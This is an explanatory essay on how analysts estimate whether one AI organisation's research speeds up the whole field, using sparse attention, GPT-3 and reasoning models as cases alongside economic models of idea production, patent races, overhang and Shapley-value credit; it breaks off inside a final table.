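# Estimating whether an AI organisation's research speeds up the whole field

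## What it means for one organisation to speed up a field

AI developers learn from one another, hire from one another and compete for the same customers, so one developer's actions can change how soon the others reach a given capability. Researchers estimate the size of this effect by comparing the field's actual progress with the progress it would have made without the organisation, or without one of the organisation's actions. Historians and economists do the same for inventors and firms in other industries. The subject has drawn unusual attention in AI because the heads of several leading labs warn of the dangers of fast progress while their own companies contribute to it.

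DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in September 2025, illustrates the problem. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard model compares each token with every token before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In DeepSeek's method, a small component that needs little computation scores the earlier tokens, and the main model then compares each token with only the 2,048 that score highest. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported much lower costs on long texts with no substantial loss of quality.

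DeepSeek's rivals soon built on sparse attention. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) dates its first use to February 2026 at Zhipu AI, August at Alibaba and Tencent, and October at Moonshot, in several cases with variants the labs designed themselves. *GLM-5* (Zhipu AI, 2026) reports that the method halved the chip time needed to process texts of 128,000 tokens. Zhipu AI adapted its model with 20 billion tokens of sparse training, compared with about 944 billion for DeepSeek.

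The method spread and saved people money. It is much harder to estimate how many weeks or months sooner the field will reach a later milestone because DeepSeek published the method.

### The basic terms

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the organisation or one of its actions. In this case, Zhipu AI would have had to build its model without DeepSeek's method.

An organisation's *gross contribution* is what it produced, before subtracting what others would have produced in its place. DeepSeek's gross contribution here is the whole method and the savings it brought to every lab that used it.

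A *timeline shift* is how much earlier or later a stated capability arrives because of an action, measured in weeks or months. If the capability arrived in June and would have arrived in August without the action, the shift is two months.

*Net acceleration* is the timeline shift that remains after accounting for replacement by others, rivals' reactions and later catch-up. It can be much smaller than the gross figure. Suppose a new method saves labs six months of work, but a second group would have published an equivalent three months later. The method makes the labs ready for a large training run in October instead of January, but the chips they need don't arrive until December. The run therefore starts in December instead of January, a net acceleration of one month.

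*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, and how soon. In the example, the first group is replaceable after three months because the second group would have done the same work by then.

A result is *overdetermined* when several groups were each about to reach it, so that removing one changes little. This has happened with sparse attention. On 18 February 2025, DeepSeek published an earlier design, *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), and Moonshot published a paper on a similar theme (TMTPost, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Unveil New Attention Mechanisms*, 2025). Moonshot's version already handled live traffic (Lu et al., *MoBA*, 2025). Similarly, on the same Monday in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture in computer science (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*,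 2026). A shared date can mislead a little, since a lab may hurry out finished work when it hears of a rival's, but both labs still had the work in hand.

### Removing a paper, a release, a researcher or a lab

An estimate depends heavily on what the estimator imagines removing. If DeepSeek had released the model without writing its paper, rivals could have worked out the method from the accompanying open-source code, and the field might have lost a few weeks of engineering. Without the release as well, rivals would have had Moonshot's design and whatever else they were testing. If one researcher had never joined the lab, it would have hired someone else, and the researcher would probably have gone to work for a competitor.

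Removing a whole lab from its founding onward changes the most and is the hardest to imagine in detail. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, describes a world without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, or the early warnings about AI risk that helped to bring them about. In this scenario, Google, Microsoft and some Chinese firms carry on the research, but they buy chips and discover that larger models work better years later than in the real world. By 2027, however, they are spending billions on training with far better hardware than real firms had in 2024. They largely catch up with the fast scenarios that people in the real world had been discussing, so the later milestones are delayed much less than the early ones.

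The catch-up in that story comes from *overhang*, which is unused potential, such as cheaper chips, that builds up during a delay and allows faster progress afterwards. The essay's author concedes that "none of this is evidence" and assumes the speed of the catch-up. Someone who thinks other firms would have taken many years to bet on scale could write an equally coherent story in which the delay persists.

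The effect of a lab never having existed also differs from the effect of closing it today. If a lab shut down this month, others could still use its publications and data centres and hire its former staff. The closure might also alarm governments into action, an effect that no count of the lab's research output would capture.

The effects of individual labs also can't simply be added together. If two labs are both about to reach the same result, removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both may delay the field by a year. The reverse happens when a company needs both of its founders. It would not exist if either were missing, so each can claim credit for the whole company. So if lab A sped up the field by three months and lab B by four, the two together did not necessarily speed it up by seven.

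The next choice is what would have replaced the organisation's work. For sparse attention, *GLM-5* provides some direct evidence because it compares alternatives. On RULER, a test of how well a model finds and uses information in long texts, the best of four other methods lost 5.7 points at 128,000 tokens compared with full attention, and the worst lost 30. DeepSeek's method, tested on a different model, lost 0.35 points. The four alternatives also saved no computation in half of the model's layers. Without DeepSeek, Zhipu AI would probably have shipped a model that was somewhat more expensive to run or somewhat worse at recall. That is a real loss, but much smaller than a comparison with no efficient method would suggest.

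Finally, the estimate depends on what is measured. The obvious measure is the date a milestone is reached, but that date depends on whose results count. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed speaking of "states of the art" in the plural, since the best result on an ordinary computer differs from the best on the world's largest cluster, and which one matters depends on the purpose of the exercise. The labs in Ding's list publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. They trail the *frontier*, the best capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A method that helps these labs may therefore bring forward the date on which a capable model becomes free to download without advancing the frontier.

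Another way to measure a speed-up is by the change in the field's rate of progress. A one-off saving of three months stays at three months, but the time saved by a faster rate keeps growing. A lab that makes the whole field 10% faster brings forward a milestone otherwise five years away by about five and a half months, and one ten years away by about eleven. Some analysts measure the rate in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains from better algorithms. Others use a capability score such as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

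A third possible meaning is an increase in the number of competitors. A cheap, public method can leave the date of every milestone unchanged and still double the number of labs that reach it within the year.

### How a lab acts on the rest of the field

The most obvious way one organisation speeds up a field is by publishing what it learns. Papers, code and downloadable models let others use a result without repeating the failed experiments behind it. Economists call this a *spillover*, a benefit that one organisation's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Any lab can benefit from spillovers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that labs with large budgets can copy from poorer ones too, especially when the poorer ones publish their models.

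A lab that keeps its method secret can also show its rivals that a result is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier in running. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several labs followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it is the *catch-up lag*. It gives a rough upper limit on how long a secret stays valuable, but it does not show when the followers would have started if nobody had gone first.

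Staff also spread knowledge when they change employers and when they gossip. A lab adds to the field's supply of skilled people by training newcomers, but mostly just redistributes that supply when it recruits from a rival. A lab's use of money and chips may likewise just redistribute them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. How much such spending speeds up the field depends on where the money and chips would otherwise have gone.

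An organisation's products earn revenue, and a success such as ChatGPT shows investors that a market exists. Products also let competitors collect a model's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that this practice can reduce several-fold the computing power a follower needs.

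A release can also put pressure on rivals, who may change their plans even if they learn nothing technical from it. After DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 free to download, the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and named DeepSeek as a reason. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

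The newest channel is AI used as a research tool. *Uplift* is the factor by which such tools raise the output of the people who use them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have with no AI model. These answers are guesses by staff about their own output, which affects the date of a milestone only indirectly. A lab's own projects benefit first, and other projects benefit once the tool is on sale.

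The channels overlap, so it is easy to double count. DeepSeek's method reached Zhipu AI as published knowledge, then had the same effect as extra chips because Zhipu AI could do more with the same hardware. An estimate that credits DeepSeek separately for the idea and for the computing power it freed counts the same saving twice.

### Who needs an estimate

Researchers choosing a job need only a narrow estimate, of the difference that one additional person makes. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a review for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Koehler (2023) judged that the vast majority of roles at such companies probably speed up AI, including roles outside research. 80,000 Hours still regards such a job as the highest-impact option for some of its readers, but warns that some roles might be extremely harmful.

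Beliefs about replaceability strongly influence decisions about whether to stay at a frontier AI company. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) quotes a former Anthropic researcher's account of colleagues who stayed because they had accepted that the race would happen anyway. Bengio also rejects the companies' argument that each must get there before the others. Whether one resignation slows the race is an empirical question that neither the colleagues' belief nor Bengio's appeal settles.

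Funders need to know whether an organisation's combined research speeds up the field, and labs need to know whether publishing a particular piece of work would. Governments need to know how much the field as a whole is speeding up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that uncertainty over how much AI will speed up its own development creates extreme planning challenges for policymakers.

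### The world without the lab

Nobody can observe how the field would have progressed without DeepSeek or OpenAI. Analysts usually estimate this with a *baseline trend*, which they get by drawing a line through past results and extending it. They then check whether a new release such as GPT-3 lies above the line.

A trend line fitted to past results already includes the lab's own work. Suppose the best score on some test would rise by 10 points a year without a certain lab, and rises by 12 with it. An analyst who fits a trend to the record gets 12. If the lab's next model lands exactly on the trend, the analyst concludes that the lab contributed nothing, though it adds two points every year. The steadier a lab's contribution, the harder it is to detect this way. Comparing the lab with its rivals does not solve the problem, because the rivals have been reading its papers and hiring its staff.

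The sparse-attention case shows that people can disagree even over the direction of an effect. In December 2025 DeepSeek-AI wrote that open models seemed to be falling further behind closed ones, and attributed this partly to their reliance on full attention, which its own sparse-attention method was meant to replace. Eleven months later Ding looked at a similar gap, by then about six months on the ECI, and suspected sparse attention as a cause. Ding studied a mathematical task that requires a model to combine information from the whole text and then look up an entry. He proved that a two-layer model with full attention always gets this task right, while sparse models of fixed depth can do little better than guess over a wide range of settings. If that weakness carries over to practical work, DeepSeek's method may have held its adopters back, and the net acceleration from it could be negative.

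There are reasons to doubt this. The task is artificial, the theorem concerns models that answer in a single pass, and Zhipu AI found almost no loss in its tests. DeepSeek-AI also described a widening gap two months before the first rival on Ding's list adopted the method. Ding accepts that differences in computing power and training play a part. Settling the question would require a comparison with the same labs over the same year using full attention, and no such comparison exists.

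How much an organisation speeds up the field is a separate question from whether the speedup is good. Two people who disagree about the merits of faster AI should, given the same evidence, arrive at the same estimate of how many months the organisation saved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that faster progress could bring benefits forward but leaves open whether it would be good overall, in part because much depends on whether dangerous capabilities arrive before the defences against them. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes a hypothetical world in which powerful AI comes somewhat later and the outcome is worse, because nobody spent the earlier years worrying about it.

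## Models that turn a contribution into months

A timeline shift is the gap between two dates, only one of which ever happens. To calculate the other with a formal model, an analyst writes an equation for how progress depends on a few quantities, changes whichever quantity the lab affected, and works out when the milestone would have arrived. Even very simple models, solved by hand with round numbers, show which facts an estimate depends on.

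### One discovery

Suppose a lab finds a training method that triples effective compute while five rivals are looking for the same method. Each rival would find it at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, so a rival searching alone would need five years on average. If the rivals work independently, their rates add up to 1 a year, so without the first lab the expected wait for one of them to find the method would be 12 months.

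The lab may have brought a milestone forward by less than 12 months, because the field keeps growing during the wait. Let g be the factor by which effective compute grows each year without the discovery, and m the factor by which the discovery multiplies it. A field without the discovery needs t extra years to make up the difference, where g^t = m, so t = ln m / ln g. With m = 3 and g = 4, t is 1.10 / 1.39 years, or 9.5 months. Without the discovery, a milestone that requires a certain amount of effective compute is therefore delayed by at most the wait for the next finder or the time ordinary growth needs to make up the difference, whichever is shorter, which here is 9.5 months.

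Later milestones move less, because once a rival rediscovers the method, the two worlds have the same method and the same chips, and they reach every later milestone on the same dates. If the rediscovery takes 12 months, a milestone due 18 months after the original discovery doesn't move.

The wait for a rival is also random. It averages 12 months but is shorter than 9.5 months slightly more than half the time. Averaged over all possible waits, the shift is 6.6 months for a milestone that the discovery makes immediately achievable, 2.4 months for one due a year later, and 0.9 months for one due two years later.

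An estimate made before anyone knows which lab will win gives a different figure. Six labs with a rate of 0.2 per year each need 10 months on average to find the method, and five labs need 12, so one lab's presence brings the discovery forward by two months. This is consistent with the 12-month figure, because the lab has a one-in-six chance of being first and saves 12 months if it is. People usually ask about a lab's effect after it has won, so they start from the 12-month figure. The lab itself has reason to care about more than the time saved. *Distributional Competition* (2026) points out that in patent races a private firm values winning the whole prize, while a planner acting for society values only the time saved compared with what rivals would have achieved anyway.

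The rivals' rate of discovery is the assumption that matters most. If each rival had a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the expected wait would be four years. The average shift for the immediate milestone would rise only from 6.6 months to 8.6, because ordinary growth still limits it to 9.5. But for the milestone two years away, the shift would rise from 0.9 months to 5.2. Nobody can observe the rivals' rate directly, and measured catch-up lags are only a rough guide to it.

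Adding the rates also assumes that the rivals search independently, but AI labs read the same papers and follow the same trends. If all five think an idea is a dead end, they act more like one searcher than five, and the wait for one of them to find it could be very long. With sparse attention, the wait was close to zero because Moonshot already had an alternative.

The result also depends on g. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms contribute about another threefold a year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A g of 4 therefore reflects little more than the growth in computing power. Including both gives a g of at least 12, which makes the same discovery worth at most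 5.3 months.

Milestones after the rediscovery arrive earlier if the gain compounds. During the 12-month wait, researchers with three times the effective compute may make other discoveries sooner. If the field progressed 10% faster for that year, it would stay about five weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been, even after the rival found the method. The strength of this feedback is the main issue in models of AI-automated research.

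### A share of the field's research

Most of what a lab does is not a single famous discovery. It employs some of the field's researchers, runs some of its experiments and produces many small improvements. Economists describe this kind of progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^φ

A is the level of the technology, for example how efficiently algorithms use computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research input, such as researchers or the computing power they use for experiments, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional input helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because researchers get in one another's way or repeat one another's work. Erdil, Besiroglu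 and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this "stepping on toes". The exponent φ (phi) describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder.

Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time leaves a left side that depends only on where A starts and where it has to finish. The right side is the running total of c·L^λ, so the field reaches the milestone when it has accumulated a fixed total of research. Once the estimator has put the milestone five years away, φ has no further effect on the delay, because both worlds need the same total.

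With constant inputs and a λ of 0.5, removing a lab that supplied 20% of L slows the field's research to 0.8^0.5, or 89%, of its former speed. Five years of work then takes 5.59 years, a delay of about seven months. If rivals hire or buy 70% of what the lab used, the field loses only 6% of its inputs, and the delay falls to about two months.

Now suppose the inputs grow 2.5-fold a year. This is in line with the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect for staff growth at frontier labs, which range from two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A field that has lost a fifth of its inputs must grow by a quarter to regain its former size, which takes ln 1.25 / ln 2.5 years, or just under three months. From then on, the smaller field has the inputs the larger one had three months earlier. A 20% cut can therefore delay a milestone by about three months at most, however distant the milestone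 and whatever the value of λ.

| Delay with λ = 0.5 | Constant inputs | Inputs growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% removed, milestone 5 years away | 7.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 20% removed, milestone 10 years away | 14.2 months | 2.9 months |
| 20% removed, rivals re-employ 70%, milestone 5 years away | 1.9 months | 0.7 months |

The results differ because growth changes when the field does most of its research. If inputs stay constant, the smaller field never replaces the missing fifth, so it falls further behind every year. If inputs grow fast, the field does most of its research in the last year or two before the milestone, when its inputs are many times what they are now. A few more weeks of research at that level make up for everything the missing lab would have done in the early years.

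This reasoning assumes that removing the lab would shrink the field without changing its growth rate. That assumption affects the answer more than any other. For example, if the lab's successes attract investors to the whole field, inputs might grow 2.5-fold a year with the lab but only 2.3-fold without it. Removing the lab would then delay a five-year milestone by 3.5 months and a ten-year milestone by nine months, even if the lab's own inputs were negligible.

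Forecasts of AI's *time horizon* show the same contrast on a larger scale. The time horizon is the length of tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, forecast when AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month. Halving the starting time horizon delayed that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the time the horizon takes to double delayed it by 4.8 years.

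In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) combined Jones's equation with the observation that time horizons and computing power had both grown at steady rates since 2019. They derived that halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they projected that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. The calculation treats computing power for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, so it excludes by assumption a takeoff driven by AI researchers. The supporting test covered just two families of models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. The calculation also concerns a slowdown in total spending, and one lab's disappearance would cause only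 part of such a slowdown, if any.

With constant inputs, the delay also depends heavily on λ. For a 20% cut and a five-year milestone, a λ of 1 gives a delay of 15 months. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, derives two successive settings for software research from λ values of 0.4 and 0.14, which give delays of 5.6 and 1.9 months. If inputs grow 2.5-fold a year, the delay is between 1.4 and 2.9 months for any λ from 0.14 to 1.

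Better data may not settle the value of λ. When research inputs and technology both grow exponentially, many pairs of λ and φ fit the data equally well, and only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ can be estimated. Erdil and colleagues studied American data on researchers and productivity from 1948 to 2014. The two series move so closely together that 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

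Estimators also have to decide which group the lab's 20% share is measured against. Erdil and colleagues describe this difficulty for chess programs, where the relevant input could be the few people working on the best engines or everyone who writes game-playing software. Similarly, a lab with 20% of the researchers at frontier companies might have 2% of all AI researchers. With constant inputs and a λ of 0.5, using the wider group reduces the estimated delay from seven months to less than three weeks.

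If a lab closed, its researchers might leave the field while its chips went to other companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. In a simple version of the equation that weights each input by its share of the cost, losing 20% of the researchers and none of the chips delays the five-year milestone by 2.3 months instead of seven.

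### Rivals that react

In the models so far, rivals carry on as before, apart from picking up the missing lab's staff and chips. In reality, they might relax because they have one fewer competitor, or try harder because they have a better chance of winning. Economists have studied this since the 1970s in models of patent races, and two of the best-known models give opposite answers.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays for all its research at the start. The payment buys a constant rate of discovery, the firms' rates add up as they did for the five rivals above, and the first firm to make the discovery takes the whole prize. Adding a rival reduces every firm's chance of winning, so each firm invests less. The first discovery still comes sooner on average, because the new firm's effort outweighs the others' cuts.

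Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed how firms in the model pay for research. Each firm pays a fixed fee at the start and then keeps paying until somebody wins. An additional rival still reduces each firm's chance of winning, but the race will probably end sooner, so a firm that spends more per month expects to do so for fewer months. This makes extra effort cheaper, so each firm works harder.

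AI labs have both kinds of cost. A data centre that a lab commits to years ahead resembles Loury's up-front payment, while salaries and rented chips resemble Lee and Wilde's running costs. The choice between the two models may not change the date of a discovery much. Suppose six labs each choose a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, costs rise with the square of the rate, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Together the labs need 10 months on average. Without one of them, the wait rises to 12 months if the other five change nothing. The five raise their rates slightly in Loury's model, which makes the wait 11.2 months, and lower them in Lee and Wilde's, which makes it 12.2 months.

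Losing the last rival has a much larger effect. Suppose only two labs are racing, each with a rate of 0.5 a year, so the expected wait is 12 months. If one disappeared and the other changed nothing, the wait would be 24 months. But with no one left to beat, the survivor slows down in both models. Under the same cost assumptions, the wait is 30 months in Loury's model and 41 in Lee and Wilde's. Loury's finding that competition reduces each firm's effort applies to firms that already have a rival.

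Both models hold the value of the prize fixed, and in a large field this assumption matters more than how firms pay for research. A lab with a successful product may convince its rivals that the prize is bigger than they thought. Suppose that without one of the six labs, the other five would value the prize 20% less. Without that lab, the wait would then be 12.6 months in Loury's model and 15.2 in Lee and Wilde's. Estimating how much a lab provoked its rivals therefore requires evidence about what those rivals believed the prize was worth, which neither model supplies.

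Rivals may also use the same resources differently. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the industry's total speed, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. The field could therefore slow down after losing a lab even if rivals took over all its researchers and chips. The 70% re-employment figure used earlier leaves this out.

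*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which concerns only safety. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

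When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the upper limit of their randomly drawn capabilities. If μ and e are both 1, each of two teams chooses a safety level of 0.5, while each of five teams chooses 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance is 67% instead of 50%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually increase the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

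This model doesn't include the date when a team wins, so it isn't evidence that an extra competitor speeds up AI, although people sometimes cite it that way. In the model, the teams' capabilities are random and one team always wins. The model does support a claim about how competition affects caution. To convert that effect into months, an estimator would need to add how much time a team saves by skipping a given amount of safety work.

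*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes time. Two firms advance at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop, and the risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, no earlier than where a firm without a competitor would stop and no later than where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may continue until the disaster happens. Removing a rival in this model can determine whether any firm reaches a milestone, but it doesn't slow the remaining firm down.

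Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They took account of their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave the same way, a lab that pulls ahead could speed up the ones behind it. Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's can't capture this, because nobody in them is ahead until the race is over. But the experiment was a simplified game, and it doesn't show how strongly a company with thousands of employees would react.

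### Overhang

A delay today may not cause an equal delay later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified possibilities for a lab that temporarily stops making its training runs bigger. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays everything afterwards by a year. In the other, the lab jumps back to an underlying curve, set by things such as the price of chips, once the pause ends, so only milestones due during the pause are late. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't claim to know where.

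If the field stops for 12 months and then moves at one and a half times its normal speed until it is back on its original schedule, a milestone due in month 18 arrives in month 24, six months late. By month 36 the field has worked for 24 months at the faster speed and made the same 36 months of progress it would have made without the pause, so a milestone due then arrives on time. Two people could report a delay of 12 months, six months or none for the same pause, depending on which milestone they chose.

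How much the field catches up depends on what kept improving during the delay. Chips may keep getting cheaper, but practical experience does not build up in the same way. AI Impacts gives the example of a training run of 10^28 operations, which would go better if the lab had done one a tenth of that size a year earlier. Progress also leads to more progress, because better models bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and help with research. A field that made no progress for a year has missed a year of these benefits, so AI Impacts considers a full return to the curve even less likely than it first appears.

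AI Impacts was writing about a government limit on training runs, which can end suddenly. The loss of a single lab doesn't restrain the others, so the size of the overhang depends on what that lab had been contributing. If it contributed an idea, chips keep accumulating while the idea is missing, and whoever finds it next can apply it to all of them at once. The model of a single discovery already includes this catch-up, so its later milestones don't move. If the lab contributed the orders that persuaded chipmakers to build factories, the chips from those factories are never made, so there is no stock of unused hardware and the delay should last longer.

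### Dividing the credit among labs

All these calculations remove one lab and leave the rest in place. Repeating them for each lab gives shares of the field's progress that need not sum to 100%, because the labs' effects aren't additive.

Suppose labs A and B together brought a milestone forward by 12 months, and each lab is credited with the delay that removing it would cause. If both were working on the same method, and either alone would have brought the milestone forward by 11 months, each lab is credited with one month. Their shares add up to 17% of the total, so most of the progress is credited to neither lab. If instead A invented a method that only works on a very large cluster of chips, and only B had such a cluster, each lab is credited with all 12 months, and their shares add up to 200%.

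The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, gives each lab a share, and the shares always add up to the total. If the labs joined the field one at a time, each would add some number of months on joining, and a lab's share is the average of that number over every possible order. In the first case, whichever lab joins first adds 11 months and the other adds one, so each averages six. In the second, the first to join adds nothing and the other adds 12, so each still averages six. Labs that contribute unequally get unequal shares. If A alone would save eight months, B alone three, and both together nine, A adds eight when it joins first and six when it joins second, for an average of seven. B adds three or one, for an average of two.

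| Case | Lost without A | Lost without B | Lost without both | Sum of the separate losses | Shapley value of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either lab is nearly enough | 1 month | 1 month | 12 months | 2 months | 6 and 6 |
| Both labs are necessary | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 and 6 |
| Unequal labs that overlap | 6 months | 1 month | 9 months | 7 months | 7 and 2 |

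*Shapley values* (2019), an essay that recommends the method to people who compare charities, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. By the usual counterfactual test, each man gets no credit, because the other would have invented calculus without him. The Shapley value gives each man half the credit. The essay applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, then by the counterfactual test none of them did any damage, because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage.

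In the first two cases in the table, A has the same Shapley value of six months, but closing A would delay the field by one month in one case and a year in the other. A government deciding whether to close A, or a researcher deciding whether to join it, needs to know the length of that delay, which the Shapley value doesn't measure. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit or blame among labs after the event.

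Defenders of the method reply that people who each consider only their own counterfactual effect can end up with a worse result together. In the essay's example, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. Each donor sees that joining the shared project adds 15 units, so both join, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. This is a good argument when both donors are still deciding. But if one has already paid into the shared project, the other can add 15 units by joining or 10 by funding a separate project, and should join. An AI researcher considering a job offer is usually closer to the second position, because the labs have already made most of their plans.

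Shapley shares also depend on how the estimator groups participants. In the case where A and B are both necessary, suppose a separate cloud company was equally necessary because B's cluster depended on it. Counting that company as a third participant reduces A's value from six months to four, although nothing about A has changed. The information needed also grows quickly with the number of participants. Ten labs have 1,024 possible combinations, including the one with no labs, and the calculation needs a milestone date for each. Only the date for the combination that actually occurred is known.

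## Comparing a breakthrough with the trend before it

An analyst can estimate how early an advance came, without building a formal model, by extending the earlier trend until it reaches the level of the new result. If a score had been rising by 6 points a year and a new model scores 3 points above the trend, the trend would have reached that score six months later, so the model came six months early.

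A result that arrives six months ahead of the trend still needs an explanation. The lab may have found a better method, spent its money sooner than its rivals, or tuned its model for the test. The analyst may also have drawn the trend line in the wrong place. These explanations imply very different dates for the next milestone.

### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model trained with about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to estimate when people in the field would have expected a model on that scale. His three methods gave dates almost two years apart.

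Cottier began with the average trend in training compute across notable AI models. This trend reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. He gave this estimate a weight of only 30%, because GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models of its day and the trend described average ones.

Cottier found that expensive models often used about ten times the computing power that the trend line predicted, as Google's chatbot Meena did in January 2020. So he looked up when the line reached a tenth of GPT-3's training compute. This happened in late July 2020, which makes GPT-3 only two months early, and he gave this estimate 50% of the weight. He still had to decide how far above the line a model can be before it counts as unusual. He left out a 2016 Google translation system that had used more than 300 times the predicted amount, but if outliers like that are normal, GPT-3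 wasn't early.

Cottier gave the remaining 20% of the weight to a remark by a researcher who had trained large language models and thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in its direction about a year early. He turned this into an expected date of May 2021. The remark is a guess about GPT-3's influence, which a trend comparison is supposed to help estimate, and Cottier acknowledged that it isn't really about when anyone expected GPT-3. Including it makes little difference, since the other two methods alone average 10.6 months.

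The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. Cottier thought the interval should probably be wider. Each method had an error of roughly ten months either way, and averaging them reduces the error to six months only if the three errors are independent. But the first two methods use the same data and trend, and if their errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would be about 3 to 19 months.

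The interval also understates how much the methods differ, since the estimates of two months and 25 months both fall outside it. Treating each weight as the probability that its method is the right one gives a 90% interval from about six months late to 31 months early.

Even a firm figure of 11 months would not show that OpenAI accelerated the field. Cottier's trend measures computing power, which is an input to research. He thought the most likely reason for the surprise was that OpenAI was willing and able to spend more on computing power than others were. If the other labs had all kept to their old plans, their later models would have come out on the same dates as before, whereas much of what followed would have come earlier if they had all moved their spending forward by 11 months. Data from before May 2020 cannot distinguish between these cases. That requires evidence about what rivals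 did next, and Cottier estimated GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind separately.

The figure also depends on when OpenAI chose to publish. Cottier guessed that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019 and that OpenAI then waited about four months longer than testing and writing required before publishing. If OpenAI had published without that delay, the research would have counted as 15 months early.

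### The acceleration of 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. According to the index's documentation, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It recalculates all scores together as new results come in, so past values can shift slightly.

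Anyone can use Epoch AI's table of scores to repeat Cottier's exercise for o1-mini, which scored 136.6. The result depends on which earlier models are included in the trend line.

| Frontier models used for the line | When the line reaches 136.6 | How early o1-mini was |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, March 2023 to June 2024 | December 2027 | 39 months |
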